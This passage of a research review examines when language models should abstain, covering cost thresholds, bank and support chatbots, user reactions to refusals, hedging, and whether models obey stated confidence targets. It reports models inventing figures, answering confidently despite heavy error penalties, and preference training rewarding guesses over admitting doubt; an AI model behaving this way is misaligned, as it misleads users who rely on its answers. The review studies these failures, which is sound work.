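Research on other financial decisions usually assumes the costs of errors. Singh and colleagues tested conventional classifiers, not language models, on 15 datasets that included credit defaults, card fraud, hospital readmissions and truck failures. They set the cost of a missed case at 10 and a false alarm at 1 in every field, so their benchmark can't show how costs differ between fields, but it shows that savings from abstention vary widely even when the costs are the same. When a review cost 0.5, passing ambiguous cases to people reduced the expected cost by 13.6% for credit and 65.3% for truck failures,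 compared with using a cost-based threshold and no reviews.

The benchmark also shows that a guarantee that holds on average can fail where errors matter most. In the card dataset, only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent, so a system could miss every fraud and still have an error rate of 0.17%. Singh and colleagues used methods that return every outcome they can't rule out, and sent a case to a person unless exactly one outcome remained. When they calibrated a method to include the true outcome in 90% of all cases, it did so in only 30.5% of the rare, high-stakes ones, averaged over the datasets. Calibrating separately for the rare class raised this to 92.2%. However, protecting the rare class meant sending many cases to a person, with the version designed to control costs deferring 71.9% on average.

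Some financial errors are easy to catch by comparing the output with its source. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on financial text and had it summarise passages that contained no absolute figures. The fine-tuned versions invented currency amounts in 90–100% of these summaries, compared with 0.8% for the original model. They often reused the same figures, such as "USD 3.3 billion", for unrelated passages. A detector that looks for disagreement between samples could miss invented figures that recur this often, but searching the source would reveal them.

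Banks that use language models publish little about when those models abstain. *Banking Done Right* (2025) reports that most financial institutions confined the technology to peripheral, low-stakes tasks. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at NatWest, a British bank, that questions customers about suspicious payments and classifies each case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive, so that the right team can take it. The agent also hands over customers who show signs of vulnerability, a rule based on the customer's needs rather than on the chance that an answer is wrong. In tests that used set trigger phrases rather than live traffic, it detected the need for a handover with precision and recall above 90%. The paper gives no confidence threshold.

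A licensed financial adviser owes clients a duty of care and carries insurance against mistakes. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) notes that AI tools offer no such protection, although the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that more than a quarter of consumers trust them for financial advice. Regulated firms that use these tools face closer supervision. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice, and Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect enforcement after the regulator found failings at more than 200 firms. Since August 2026, banks in the European Union have had to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Voicebot nie będzie mógł udawać konsultanta. AI Act zmienia bankowość* (2026).

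### Customer and IT support

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for a wrong answer from its support chatbot. The chatbot had told a grieving customer that they could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the policy on another page of the same website didn't allow. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, and rejected the argument that the customer should have checked the answer against the policy page. A company therefore can't count on its customers to catch errors, though in this case money could largely undo the harm.

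When a model abstains in customer support, the query goes to a member of staff, and there are figures for what that costs. Gupta cites an industry average of $17.19 for a phone request to a North American IT service desk and $37.52 for an in-person visit. Dividing the Air Canada award by such a figure would not give a usable ratio of error cost to abstention cost, because most wrong answers never lead to a claim.

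Gupta had no comparable average for misrouted IT tickets and assumed that each one cost five times as much as human triage. At that ratio, Chow's rule deferred every ticket in seven of the eight tests of prompted language models. In the eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples routed 19 of 1,000 tickets, all correctly. This reduced the average cost per ticket only from 1.00 to 0.981 times the cost of human triage. With so few tickets routed, the model's true accuracy on such tickets could be as low as 82.4%, just above the 80% needed to break even.

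Gupta also varied the assumed cost of a wrong route for the trained word-based classifier, and chose each cutoff on the calibration data in steps of 0.01. The last column compares the result with whichever simple policy costs less, routing every ticket or routing none.

| Cost of a wrong route | Cutoff from Chow's rule | Cutoff chosen on graded tickets | Cost per ticket | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
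| 2 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.298 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.482 | 36.9% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.586 | 41.4% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.684 | 31.6% |

The threshold saves the most when errors are moderately expensive. If a wrong route costs twice as much as triage, routing everything is nearly as good as using a threshold. As wrong routes become very expensive, the best policy gets closer to routing nothing. A service desk should therefore estimate its own costs before building a detector. It should also allow for mistakes by triage staff, which Gupta's model leaves out.

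A good handover reduces the downsides of abstaining. In the customer-service system described in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), staff who take over an unresolved chat see the customer's question, the necessary context, the agent's attempted answer and the evidence it retrieved. The customer then has less to repeat, and the company can use the corrected case to improve the agent.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five support agents at Nubank, a bank with over 100 million users. The agents pass a conversation to a person when the request is outside their set procedures, when they can't retrieve the data or when their confidence is low. The bank tracks how satisfied customers are and how many problems it solves without staff. It can usually raise satisfaction by solving fewer problems without staff, for instance by giving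 all the hard cases to people, so neither figure alone can justify a threshold. The paper doesn't publish the confidence level that triggers a handover.

### The use matters more than the sector

Two uses within the same bank can call for different thresholds. Gupta and colleagues compared customers' ratings of Nubank's AI agents and expert human agents, using a score based on whether the customer would recommend the service. The AI agents scored 1.1 points lower than the human agents for card management and 23.6 points lower for debt management. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have handled different mixes of cases, but it suggests that customers gain more from a handover to a person in debt management, which is a reason to set τ lower for that agent.

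Error costs also depend on who reads the answer. A consumer filing a legal complaint can't check a citation as a lawyer can, so they have to rely on whatever the system leaves in or takes out. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) describes an error detector built for a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on their rights. In 115 conversations, the detector caught 81% of the errors running on Llama 3.1 and 94% running on GPT-4o mini. These rates may be too high, because the reviewers started from the detector's own output when they looked for errors. Precision was about 54% with either model, so nearly half of the flags were false alarms, which a lawyer could catch by looking up each flagged sentence.

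The detector also rates the severity of each suspected error from 1 to 5 and ignores anything below 4. In one conversation, it gave an unsupported phone number a 5 and a polite closing offer a 1. This is a rough way to account for some errors in an answer being more harmful than others, since a wrong phone number could stop someone from making a complaint.

The effect of a professional reader can be added to Chow's rule. Suppose the reader catches a share d of the errors and correcting each one costs r. An error in a draft then has an average cost of

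e′ = (1 − d) × e + d × r,

and the cutoff becomes c/e′. The table applies this to the running example with e = 25 and c = r = 1, values chosen only for illustration.

| Errors the reader catches | Average cost of an error, e′ | Cutoff | Bands shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 0.04 | A |
| 50% | 13 | 0.08 | A |
| 80% | 5.8 | 0.17 | A–B |
| 95% | 2.2 | 0.45 | A–D |

The first row describes a patient or customer who acts on the answer alone. With the same model, detector and subject matter, a careful professional could benefit from seeing drafts from three more bands. Reading a draft also takes time, which lowers the cutoff. If that time counts as a loss of 0.3, the cutoff in the last row is (1 − 0.3)/2.2, or 0.32, and band D is no longer worth showing.

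A loose threshold for professionals is therefore safe only if they catch most errors, and a duty to check doesn't guarantee that they will. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which physicians shown wrong output from a language model often missed the errors and made less accurate diagnoses. Demir describes a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. A deployer can estimate d by planting known errors among the drafts and counting how many the readers find.

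In professional use, the system can also complete the work and send it to a person for approval. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in companies, distinguishes this from abstaining on the task, and measures the reliability of the agent and its reviewers together. A hospital or law firm using that measure would judge a threshold by the errors that remain after review, including those that reviewers approved.

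## How users respond when the system declines to answer

The harm from an abstention depends partly on how the user reacts. A user who gets no answer may be annoyed, stop using the assistant, or guess. Most research on these reactions has measured annoyance, usually among paid participants who had no real need for the answer.

### People prefer a wrong answer to none

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 599 US adults each saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with responses that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. One group saw nine correct answers and nine false ones. For the other participants, the system declined either 2 (11%) or 4 (22%) of the questions, and half of the remaining answers were false. About half of the people who saw abstentions read only "I'm unable to answer that question."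 The rest also read a reason, either a lack of relevant information or conflicting information. The researchers call these messages refusals, but none of them was on safety grounds, so they count as abstentions.

Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. The figures for correct and false answers are estimates from the published averages.

| Response | Average satisfaction |
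|---|---|
| Correct answer | about 3.75 |
| False answer | about 3.0 |
| Abstention with a reason, 11% of questions | 1.91 |
| Abstention with a reason, 22% of questions | 1.41 |
| Abstention without a reason, either frequency | 1.23 to 1.24 |

Participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones, but still found them much more satisfying than no answer. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with rare abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91, but the increase for frequent ones, from 1.24 to 1.41, was not statistically significant. Even when abstentions were rare and came with a reason, average satisfaction over all 18 responses was 3.21, slightly below the 3.38 in the group that always got an answer.

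Ratings of the system as a whole, which covered competence, trust, usefulness and willingness to use it again, did not differ significantly between the groups. A deployer who asks for a rating after every response would therefore see a penalty for abstaining that a survey at the end of the session might miss. An exception was people who strongly disliked uncertainty, who rated the system that always answered 0.41 points higher than the systems that abstained. They also saw less difference in accuracy between correct and false answers, so they were less able to spot the false ones.

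Abstaining did not make the remaining answers seem more accurate to users. The answers were in fact no more accurate, because half of those shown were false in every group. A useful detector would lower that share, and users might notice over weeks of use, but this experiment could not test that because a session had only 18 questions and gave no feedback.

### Whether users leave

A user who gives a low rating may still keep using the system. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) estimated how often real users stopped writing after a refusal, using public logs of conversations with 15 models. Simply comparing refused and answered prompts would exaggerate the effect, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model does. Kireyev's four-step method relies on the randomness in how models generate text, because of which a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer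 an almost identical one in another.

1. Keep the conversations whose first prompt a moderation tool scores as at least slightly risky.
2. Have a language model label each first response as a refusal or not.
3. Compare refused prompts with answered ones that have a similar meaning and a similar risk score.
4. Measure the difference in how often the user sent another message.

Adjusting for differences between prompts changes the results a great deal for some models. Koala-13b users were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when Kireyev compared similar prompts.

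The logs allowed precise estimates for 13 pairs of model and log. A refusal cut the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in 7 of them and had no clear effect in the other 6. The drop was 17.4 points for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 9.8 points for the January 2024 version, and close to zero for GPT-4.1-mini. It also depended on who was using the model. For GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample with more risky conversations.

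In one log, 78% of the messages that users typed after GPT-3.5-turbo refused a request repeated or escalated that request, so a follow-up message isn't always a good sign.

These results may not fully apply to abstention, because the models are old and the refusals mostly concerned risky requests. After a safety refusal, a user may believe that the model knows the answer and could be persuaded to give it. Users who are told that the model can't answer reliably have less reason to try again, but they also have less reason to feel accused of something, so it isn't clear which kind of response makes users more likely to leave.

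An operator with an external threshold can measure the effect of abstention more directly by randomly showing or withholding drafts with scores close to τ for a few weeks, then comparing what users do next. This test does little harm because answering and abstaining have almost the same expected loss near a well-chosen threshold.

Kireyev cites Pasch's (2025) analysis of about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Models won 8% of the time when they refused on ethical grounds, compared with 36% otherwise. This evidence has the same limitation, because Pasch did not adjust for differences between the prompts that models refused and those they answered.

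Li, Yeh and colleagues (2020) come closer to abstention by studying conversations in which a bank's chatbot got stuck. About 45% of long-term abandonments came after a single failure to make progress, and 90% after three or fewer. These figures cover only the users who left. To tell how much a failure raises the chance of losing a customer, a bank would also need to know how many users met the same failures and stayed.

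### What people do with a wrong answer, or without one

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people don't ignore doubtful answers, which makes abstaining more valuable. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. The table shows how often people declined.

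| Experiment | No AI | AI advice | No AI, money at stake | AI advice, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live advice on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded advice on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: as 1b, with reminders of any stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: as 3, but advice always on screen | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

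When no money was at stake, people who had AI advice answered correctly 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with the advice averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those without it.

When money was at stake, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining. The second experiment's results imply that people with AI advice lost about 6 cents per question and people without it lost about 1 cent. The stakes made people with AI advice consult it less and answer more accurately, but they still declined far less often than people without it.

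People in the groups without AI were in roughly the same position as a user whose system abstains. They relied on their own knowledge, and they admitted ignorance more often and got more questions right than people with AI. Abstaining on a wrong draft can therefore help the user even if nobody else answers the question. The experiments don't show how strongly people defer to a model that is usually right, though deferring to one would often be sensible.

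An abstention may also affect how people treat later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight decisions about personal finance. One version of the AI advised on all eight. Another withheld advice on two, after the instructions had explained that it would advise only when its input was likely to help. Both versions gave sound advice on the last two decisions.

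The 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest changed 53.3% of their decisions to match this final advice if the AI had sometimes abstained, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Everyone else did so slightly less often with the AI that abstained (68.1% against 73.4%), but the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that self-rated experts find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgment, and that abstentions give them a rest.

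On two of the decisions where the other version could abstain, the AI that always advised told participants to choose a different, equally good option, even if their own choice was already sound. This needless contradiction may have made some participants less receptive, which weakens the comparison. The abstentions were also random, so the experiment measures how participants reacted to the policy, not the benefit of filtering out bad advice. It gives a deployer with professional users a reason to explain the abstention policy in advance, but no reason to choose a particular τ.

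### Why satisfaction can't set the threshold

Suppose the bank chose τ to maximise satisfaction, and its customers reacted like the participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. Compared with a correct answer, a false one lowers satisfaction by 0.75 points and an abstention with a reason lowers it by 1.84. Under Chow's rule, the bank would then withhold a draft only if its probability of error exceeded 1.84/0.75, or about 2.5. No probability can exceed 1, so the bank would show every draft, even those certain to be wrong.

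The next table applies the same ratings to the running example. It uses 1.91 for every abstention, which is generous when abstentions are frequent.

| Bands answered | Errors shown | Average satisfaction | Total cost at e = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–E | 1,350 | 3.65 | 13,500 |
| A–D | 1,000 | 3.58 | 10,500 |
| A–C | 560 | 3.43 | 7,100 |
| A–B | 260 | 3.18 | 5,600 |
| A | 100 | 2.82 | 6,000 |

Satisfaction is highest when the system shows all 1,350 errors, mainly because people rate an answer when they read it. A customer who is pleased to learn that the transfer limit is 2,000 euros hasn't yet had a transfer rejected. Retention over a few days or weeks also misses harm that arrives later or that the user never traces to the answer. Tuning τ on either measure alone therefore rewards confident errors. Nahar and colleagues warn that training models on human preferences could have the same effect,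 because a model would be rewarded more for guessing than for admitting doubt.

The deployer should count users' impatience with abstentions in c, the cost of an abstention, and still estimate e, the cost of an error, separately. If an abstention raises the chance that a customer leaves by Δ, and losing a customer costs V, the deployer adds Δ × V to c. Suppose c is otherwise 1, Δ is 10 percentage points and V is 5. Then c rises to 1.5, and with e = 10 the cutoff moves from 0.10 to 0.15. In the running example, the bank would still answer only bands A and B. Some customers also leave after discovering an error, so the deployer should add the same kind of term to e. Otherwise the cutoff would be too high.

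The cost of an abstention may also rise with frequency, as the results on giving reasons suggest. If the system declines a share a of queries and each abstention costs c(a), one more abstention adds

c(a) + a × c′(a),

because it also makes the others slightly more irritating. For example, let c be 1 when the bank declines 15% of queries and 1.2 when it declines 30%. Withholding band C as well as D and E then raises the cost of abstentions from 1,500 to 3,600, an increase of 2,100 for 300 fewer errors. That is worthwhile if an error costs more than 7, whereas with a constant c it would be worthwhile above 5. At e = 10, the bank should still withhold band C.

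### Hedged answers

A system can show a doubtful draft with a warning instead of withholding it. The model's own hedging is a poor guide to which drafts need a warning. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of wrong answers in its tests contained no hedge. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time and answers without one 40.2%, and hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56. The system should therefore use a separate detector to choose which drafts get a warning.

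People respond to well-placed warnings. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedges appeared on exactly the turns where the AI was wrong, and people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. When the system's own uncertainty determined where hedges appeared, 29 were on wrong turns and 13 on correct ones. Acceptance fell by about 16 points on hedged wrong turns and by 18 points on correct turns overall. Neither change was statistically significant, but their similar sizes raise the possibility that imprecise warnings make people warier of all the AI's answers.

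Even perfect placement left a third of people accepting the wrong answer, so a hedge is a weak substitute for abstaining when errors are serious. If acceptance drops from 59% to 34%, a wrong answer with a hedge does about 58% as much harm as one without. Suppose that a hedge on a correct answer costs 0.3, because the reader hesitates or checks it needlessly. With c = 1 and e = 10, a hedged draft has an expected cost of

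5.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 5.5p.

The expected loss from hedging is lower than that from showing the draft plainly when p is above 6.7%, and lower than that from abstaining when p is below 12.7%. In the running example, only band B falls in that range, and hedging there reduces the total loss of 5,600 by 120.

### Less specific answers

A doubtful claim often has a vaguer version that is more likely to be true. A model that has low confidence in Amelia Earhart's exact date of birth may still give the correct year. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) turns this idea into a method called selective abstraction.

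1. The model writes an answer and splits it into single claims.
2. It gives its confidence in each claim.
3. For each claim below a confidence threshold, it writes a series of increasingly vague versions and gives its confidence in each.
4. The system keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, or drops the claim if none does.
5. The model combines the remaining claims into a new answer.

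Coverage here means the share of the original information that survives. To measure it, the researchers count how many people or things a claim could describe. If a claim fits n of the N entities in a database, its information is

I = 1 − log n / log N.

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the claim's information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

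Across five models, selective abstraction reduced the area under the risk–coverage curve by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on other subjects, compared with deleting doubtful claims. It can't make a model with very little knowledge reliable. When gpt-oss-120b wrote biographies, a strict threshold kept 76% of the information but still left 64% of claims unsupported by Wikipedia, down from 81%. The average time per answer rose from 109 to 281 seconds.

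Goren and colleagues also propose a way to choose the threshold for a target error rate α. For each claim in a calibration set, they find the lowest threshold at which the surviving version is correct, then pick a threshold high enough for a share 1 − α of the claims. This limits errors as a share of all the original claims, including those the system drops, so it is more lenient than a cap on selective risk. The guarantee relies on the claims being interchangeable, although claims in the same answer are often wrong together. A hundred claims from five answers therefore provide less information about future errors than a hundred claims from separate answers.

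It is less clear whether users would welcome the less specific answers. In 100 blind comparisons, a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol judges found the less specific answer more useful 58 times and the original 21 times. But when GPT-5.2 had written the answers, the panel preferred the original by 12 to 3, often because both versions were about equally correct and the original had more detail. A person who rated 30 of the pairs agreed with the panel on 25, but nobody in the test was judging an answer to their own question.

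A vaguer answer is useful only if it still solves the user's problem. A balance of "at least 1,000 euros" is enough information for a bank customer who wants to transfer 500 euros, but not for one who wants to transfer 1,800.

People seem to prefer partial answers to flat refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated responses to potentially risky requests, and general information without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half. Those partial answers were deliberately vague and gave no indication that anything had been withheld. That approach is unsuitable for abstention because users need to know that a detail is missing before they can look for it elsewhere.

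### Clarifying questions

Some drafts are doubtful because the question leaves something out. The models tested in *Wrong with Confidence* were wrong 52.0% of the time when they answered questions that didn't specify what they referred to. Only 27 of the 471 answers stated an assumption or pointed out the missing context. If the bank's customer hasn't said which account they mean, asking them is better than guessing or abstaining.

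A question from the assistant can also make people less careful with the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people plans for everyday tasks such as buying a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
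| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People were more likely to overlook mistakes on topics they had just discussed, accepting 60% of plans with such a mistake compared with 43% of plans with a mistake elsewhere. For example, an assistant might ask whether the customer wants to fit the lock themselves and follow that preference, but recommend a lock that arrives after the deadline.

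These questions were about preferences, not doubt, but the lesson for a threshold is similar. The detector should score the new draft again after the user replies, and the deployer should not assume that a user who has just answered a question will check the result. On the generous assumption that everyone who didn't accept a faulty plan had caught the mistake, readers caught 61% of the errors without the questions and 48% with them. If an uncaught error costs 10, and correcting a caught error and abstaining each cost 1, the abstention cutoff falls from 0.22 to 0.18.

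### Handing the user to a person

None of these experiments let users continue with a member of staff when the system abstained. The rating of 1.23 out of 5 that participants gave abstentions therefore probably overstates how annoying a prompt handover would be, but it may be about right for a customer who waits half an hour and gives up.

A deployer can include those customers in c. Let g be the share who stay until someone helps them, k the average cost of a completed handover, including any mistakes by staff, and u the loss to a customer who leaves without an answer. Then

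c = g × k + (1 − g) × u.

Suppose declining to answer costs the bank 1 if the customer stays in the queue for staff (k) and 4 if the customer leaves (u), while a wrong answer costs 10. If 60% of customers stay, the average cost of declining (c) is 2.2 and the cutoff is an error rate of 22%, so the bank should show answers in band C, where 20% are wrong. If a shorter queue raises the share who stay to 90%, c falls to 1.3 and the cutoff to 13%, and the bank should send band C questions to staff.

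## Whether models follow a threshold stated in the prompt

The thresholds discussed so far are applied outside the model, which drafts its answer without information about τ. A deployer could instead state a confidence target in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. This needs no detector, calibration set or access to the model's probabilities, and an operator can change the target by editing a sentence. But it works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right and compares that estimate with the target. In most of the tests below, models did this comparison badly.

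### The penalty behind a confidence target

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess partly because tests reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews, nine give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so a guess can raise a model's score but not lower it. The paper proposes giving each question an instruction that states a confidence target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

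If an answer has a probability q of being correct, giving it earns on average

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t).

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when this expression is positive. Multiplying by 1 − t gives q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t, which simplifies to

q > t.

The formula gives a penalty of 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, which is a misprint. With a penalty of 2, answering would pay above 67% confidence.)

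A deployer who already has a cost ratio for Chow's rule needs to subtract 1 from it to get the prompt's penalty, because the penalty measures how far an error scores below an abstention rather than below a correct answer. The bank's threshold of τ = 0.25 treats an error as four times as bad as an abstention, so the matching prompt has t = 0.75 and a penalty of 3.

Earlier benchmarks also penalized errors, but most did not state the penalty in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues object that no single model can then be best, because how often a model should abstain depends on the size of the penalty. If the prompt states the confidence target, one model can in principle do well at every target. They call this behavioural calibration, and an evaluator can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets, without asking the model for a numerical confidence.

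### Large penalties, little abstention

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 models questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science, with a stated penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty hardly changed either figure. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when its answer has a more than 99% chance of being right. A model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages 0.9 − 100 × 0.1 = −9.1 points per question, while one that never answers scores 0. Models trained to reason at length, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than the rest.

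In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested one possible explanation, that the models couldn't tell which answers were doubtful. They ran ten models from 2025 through RiskEval, a framework that asks for a confidence figure along with each answer, with penalties of up to 100. The models' stated confidence was often informative about which answers were right, but both the confidence and the abstention rate stayed about the same as the penalty rose. Telling the models to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made a negligible difference.

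### Abstaining more without following the target

A model may also abstain often for reasons unrelated to the target. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026) separated this behavior from the effect of the target. The main tests used 500 short factual questions and 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from three training stages of four model families. Each prompt stated a target in a form equivalent to the one above. Half the prompts also told the model to reply only with an answer or the words "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained, with four other open models for comparison.

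| Model | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 0.5, with the line | t = 0.9, with the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 59% | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

The extra line raised abstention sharply, while changing the target had almost no effect. At t = 0.75, the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%, and even with no scoring rule in the prompt it raised it from 4% to 54%. Raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 should never lower abstention, but it did, by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it. An evaluator who tested only one target, with the line included, could easily take the 91% as evidence that the models were following the target.

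Decisions on individual questions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at one target should decline it at every stricter one. Without the line, the 12 models broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one broke it on 40%. Moon notes that the stated target might change how confident a model is, which would make some of these reversals reasonable.

Moon also tested the models with prompts that showed a model its own answer, the probability that it was correct, and the target, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target, the 12 models averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 and Phi-4 reached 0.31, so these two could apply the rule to some extent when given the probability. But on ordinary questions, where they had to estimate the probability themselves, raising the target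 from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by only about 3 points.

### Models that do respond

Other experiments have found a clear response to the stated threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They told each model to rate its confidence silently, answer if the rating was above a target between 0% and 100%, and otherwise abstain by choosing a fifth option. The target strongly affected how often GPT-4o abstained, as did the model's confidence, which the researchers had measured beforehand without the fifth option.

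GPT-4o still switched from answering to abstaining at the wrong target. The fitted curve implies that on a question where it was 80% confident, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the target was 46%. On the same curve, its abstention rate for that question also rose gradually, from about 24% at a target of 10% to 81% at a target of 90%, whereas a model that followed the instruction would go from 0% to 100%. Across all the questions, according to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% at a target of 10%, even though picking one of four options at random would be right 25% of the time.

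Gemma's response to a stated threshold depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the target reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that. This was far too little, since Gemma was right only about 54% of the time when it answered nearly every question in another part of the study. Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 of them produced more than 80% abstention at a target of 100%. They used the one that produced 100% abstention. Gemma can therefore change how often it abstains in response to a stated threshold, but the researchers chose the prompt partly because it produced that change.

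With the chosen prompt, a one-point increase in confidence offset a 0.66-point increase in the target in Gemma's decisions, whereas exact compliance would give a ratio of 1. Gemma therefore gave its confidence too little weight relative to the target, but this doesn't show that the target had too small an effect. GPT-4o's ratio was 1.80, so it gave its confidence too much weight relative to the target.

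The same study has direct evidence that models use some internal measure of confidence when they decide whether to abstain. When the researchers altered Gemma's activations to raise or lower its confidence, with no target in the prompt, its abstention rate ranged from 7.0% to 66.5%. Models seem unreliable at translating the number in the prompt into the cutoff they apply.

Frontier models may be better at following a stated threshold. Moon reports that in a 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, four frontier models abstained more as the target rose. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains. A deployer who can change only the prompt should therefore grade a sample of answers for each combination of wording and target to find its operating point.

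### Moving the same target outside the model

If a model states its confidence but doesn't use it to decide whether to answer, the system can compare that confidence with the threshold instead. Wang and colleagues did this for the RiskEval results, withholding every answer whose stated confidence was below the level the penalty required. The table shows average scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, for penalties of 10 or more. The scores are divided by 1 plus the penalty to put different penalties on one scale, and always abstaining scores 0.

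| Model | Average stated confidence | Model decides | Threshold applied outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

All ten models improved but still scored below 0. An external threshold ensures that a model's stated confidence is compared with the cutoff, but it doesn't correct that confidence. The models' stated confidence was far too high on these questions, so many wrong answers passed even a strict threshold. GPT-5-nano came closest to 0, probably because it seldom claimed to be more than 90% sure, so the system withheld nearly all its answers.

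Moon recalibrated each of the 12 models' self-verification scores against graded answers to the same set of questions, never using an answer's own grade to score it. At t = 0.5, the external threshold answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, while the prompt with the "I abstain" line answered 7% with 82% accuracy. The external threshold scored higher for all 12 models, mainly because it answered more questions. At t = 0.75, the external threshold answered 17%, and the difference in score was too small to show which method was better. At t = 0.9, it answered 4% and scored almost exactly the same as always abstaining.

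Even a recalibrated threshold adds little at strict targets for models this weak. But its coverage falls as the target rises, which stating the target in the prompt did not guarantee.

### Training for one penalty or for many

If prompts don't work, a developer can build the penalty into training. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Mohamadi and colleagues' variant, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 0 for "I don't know" and subtracts λ points for a wrong answer. The model should then learn to answer when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ).

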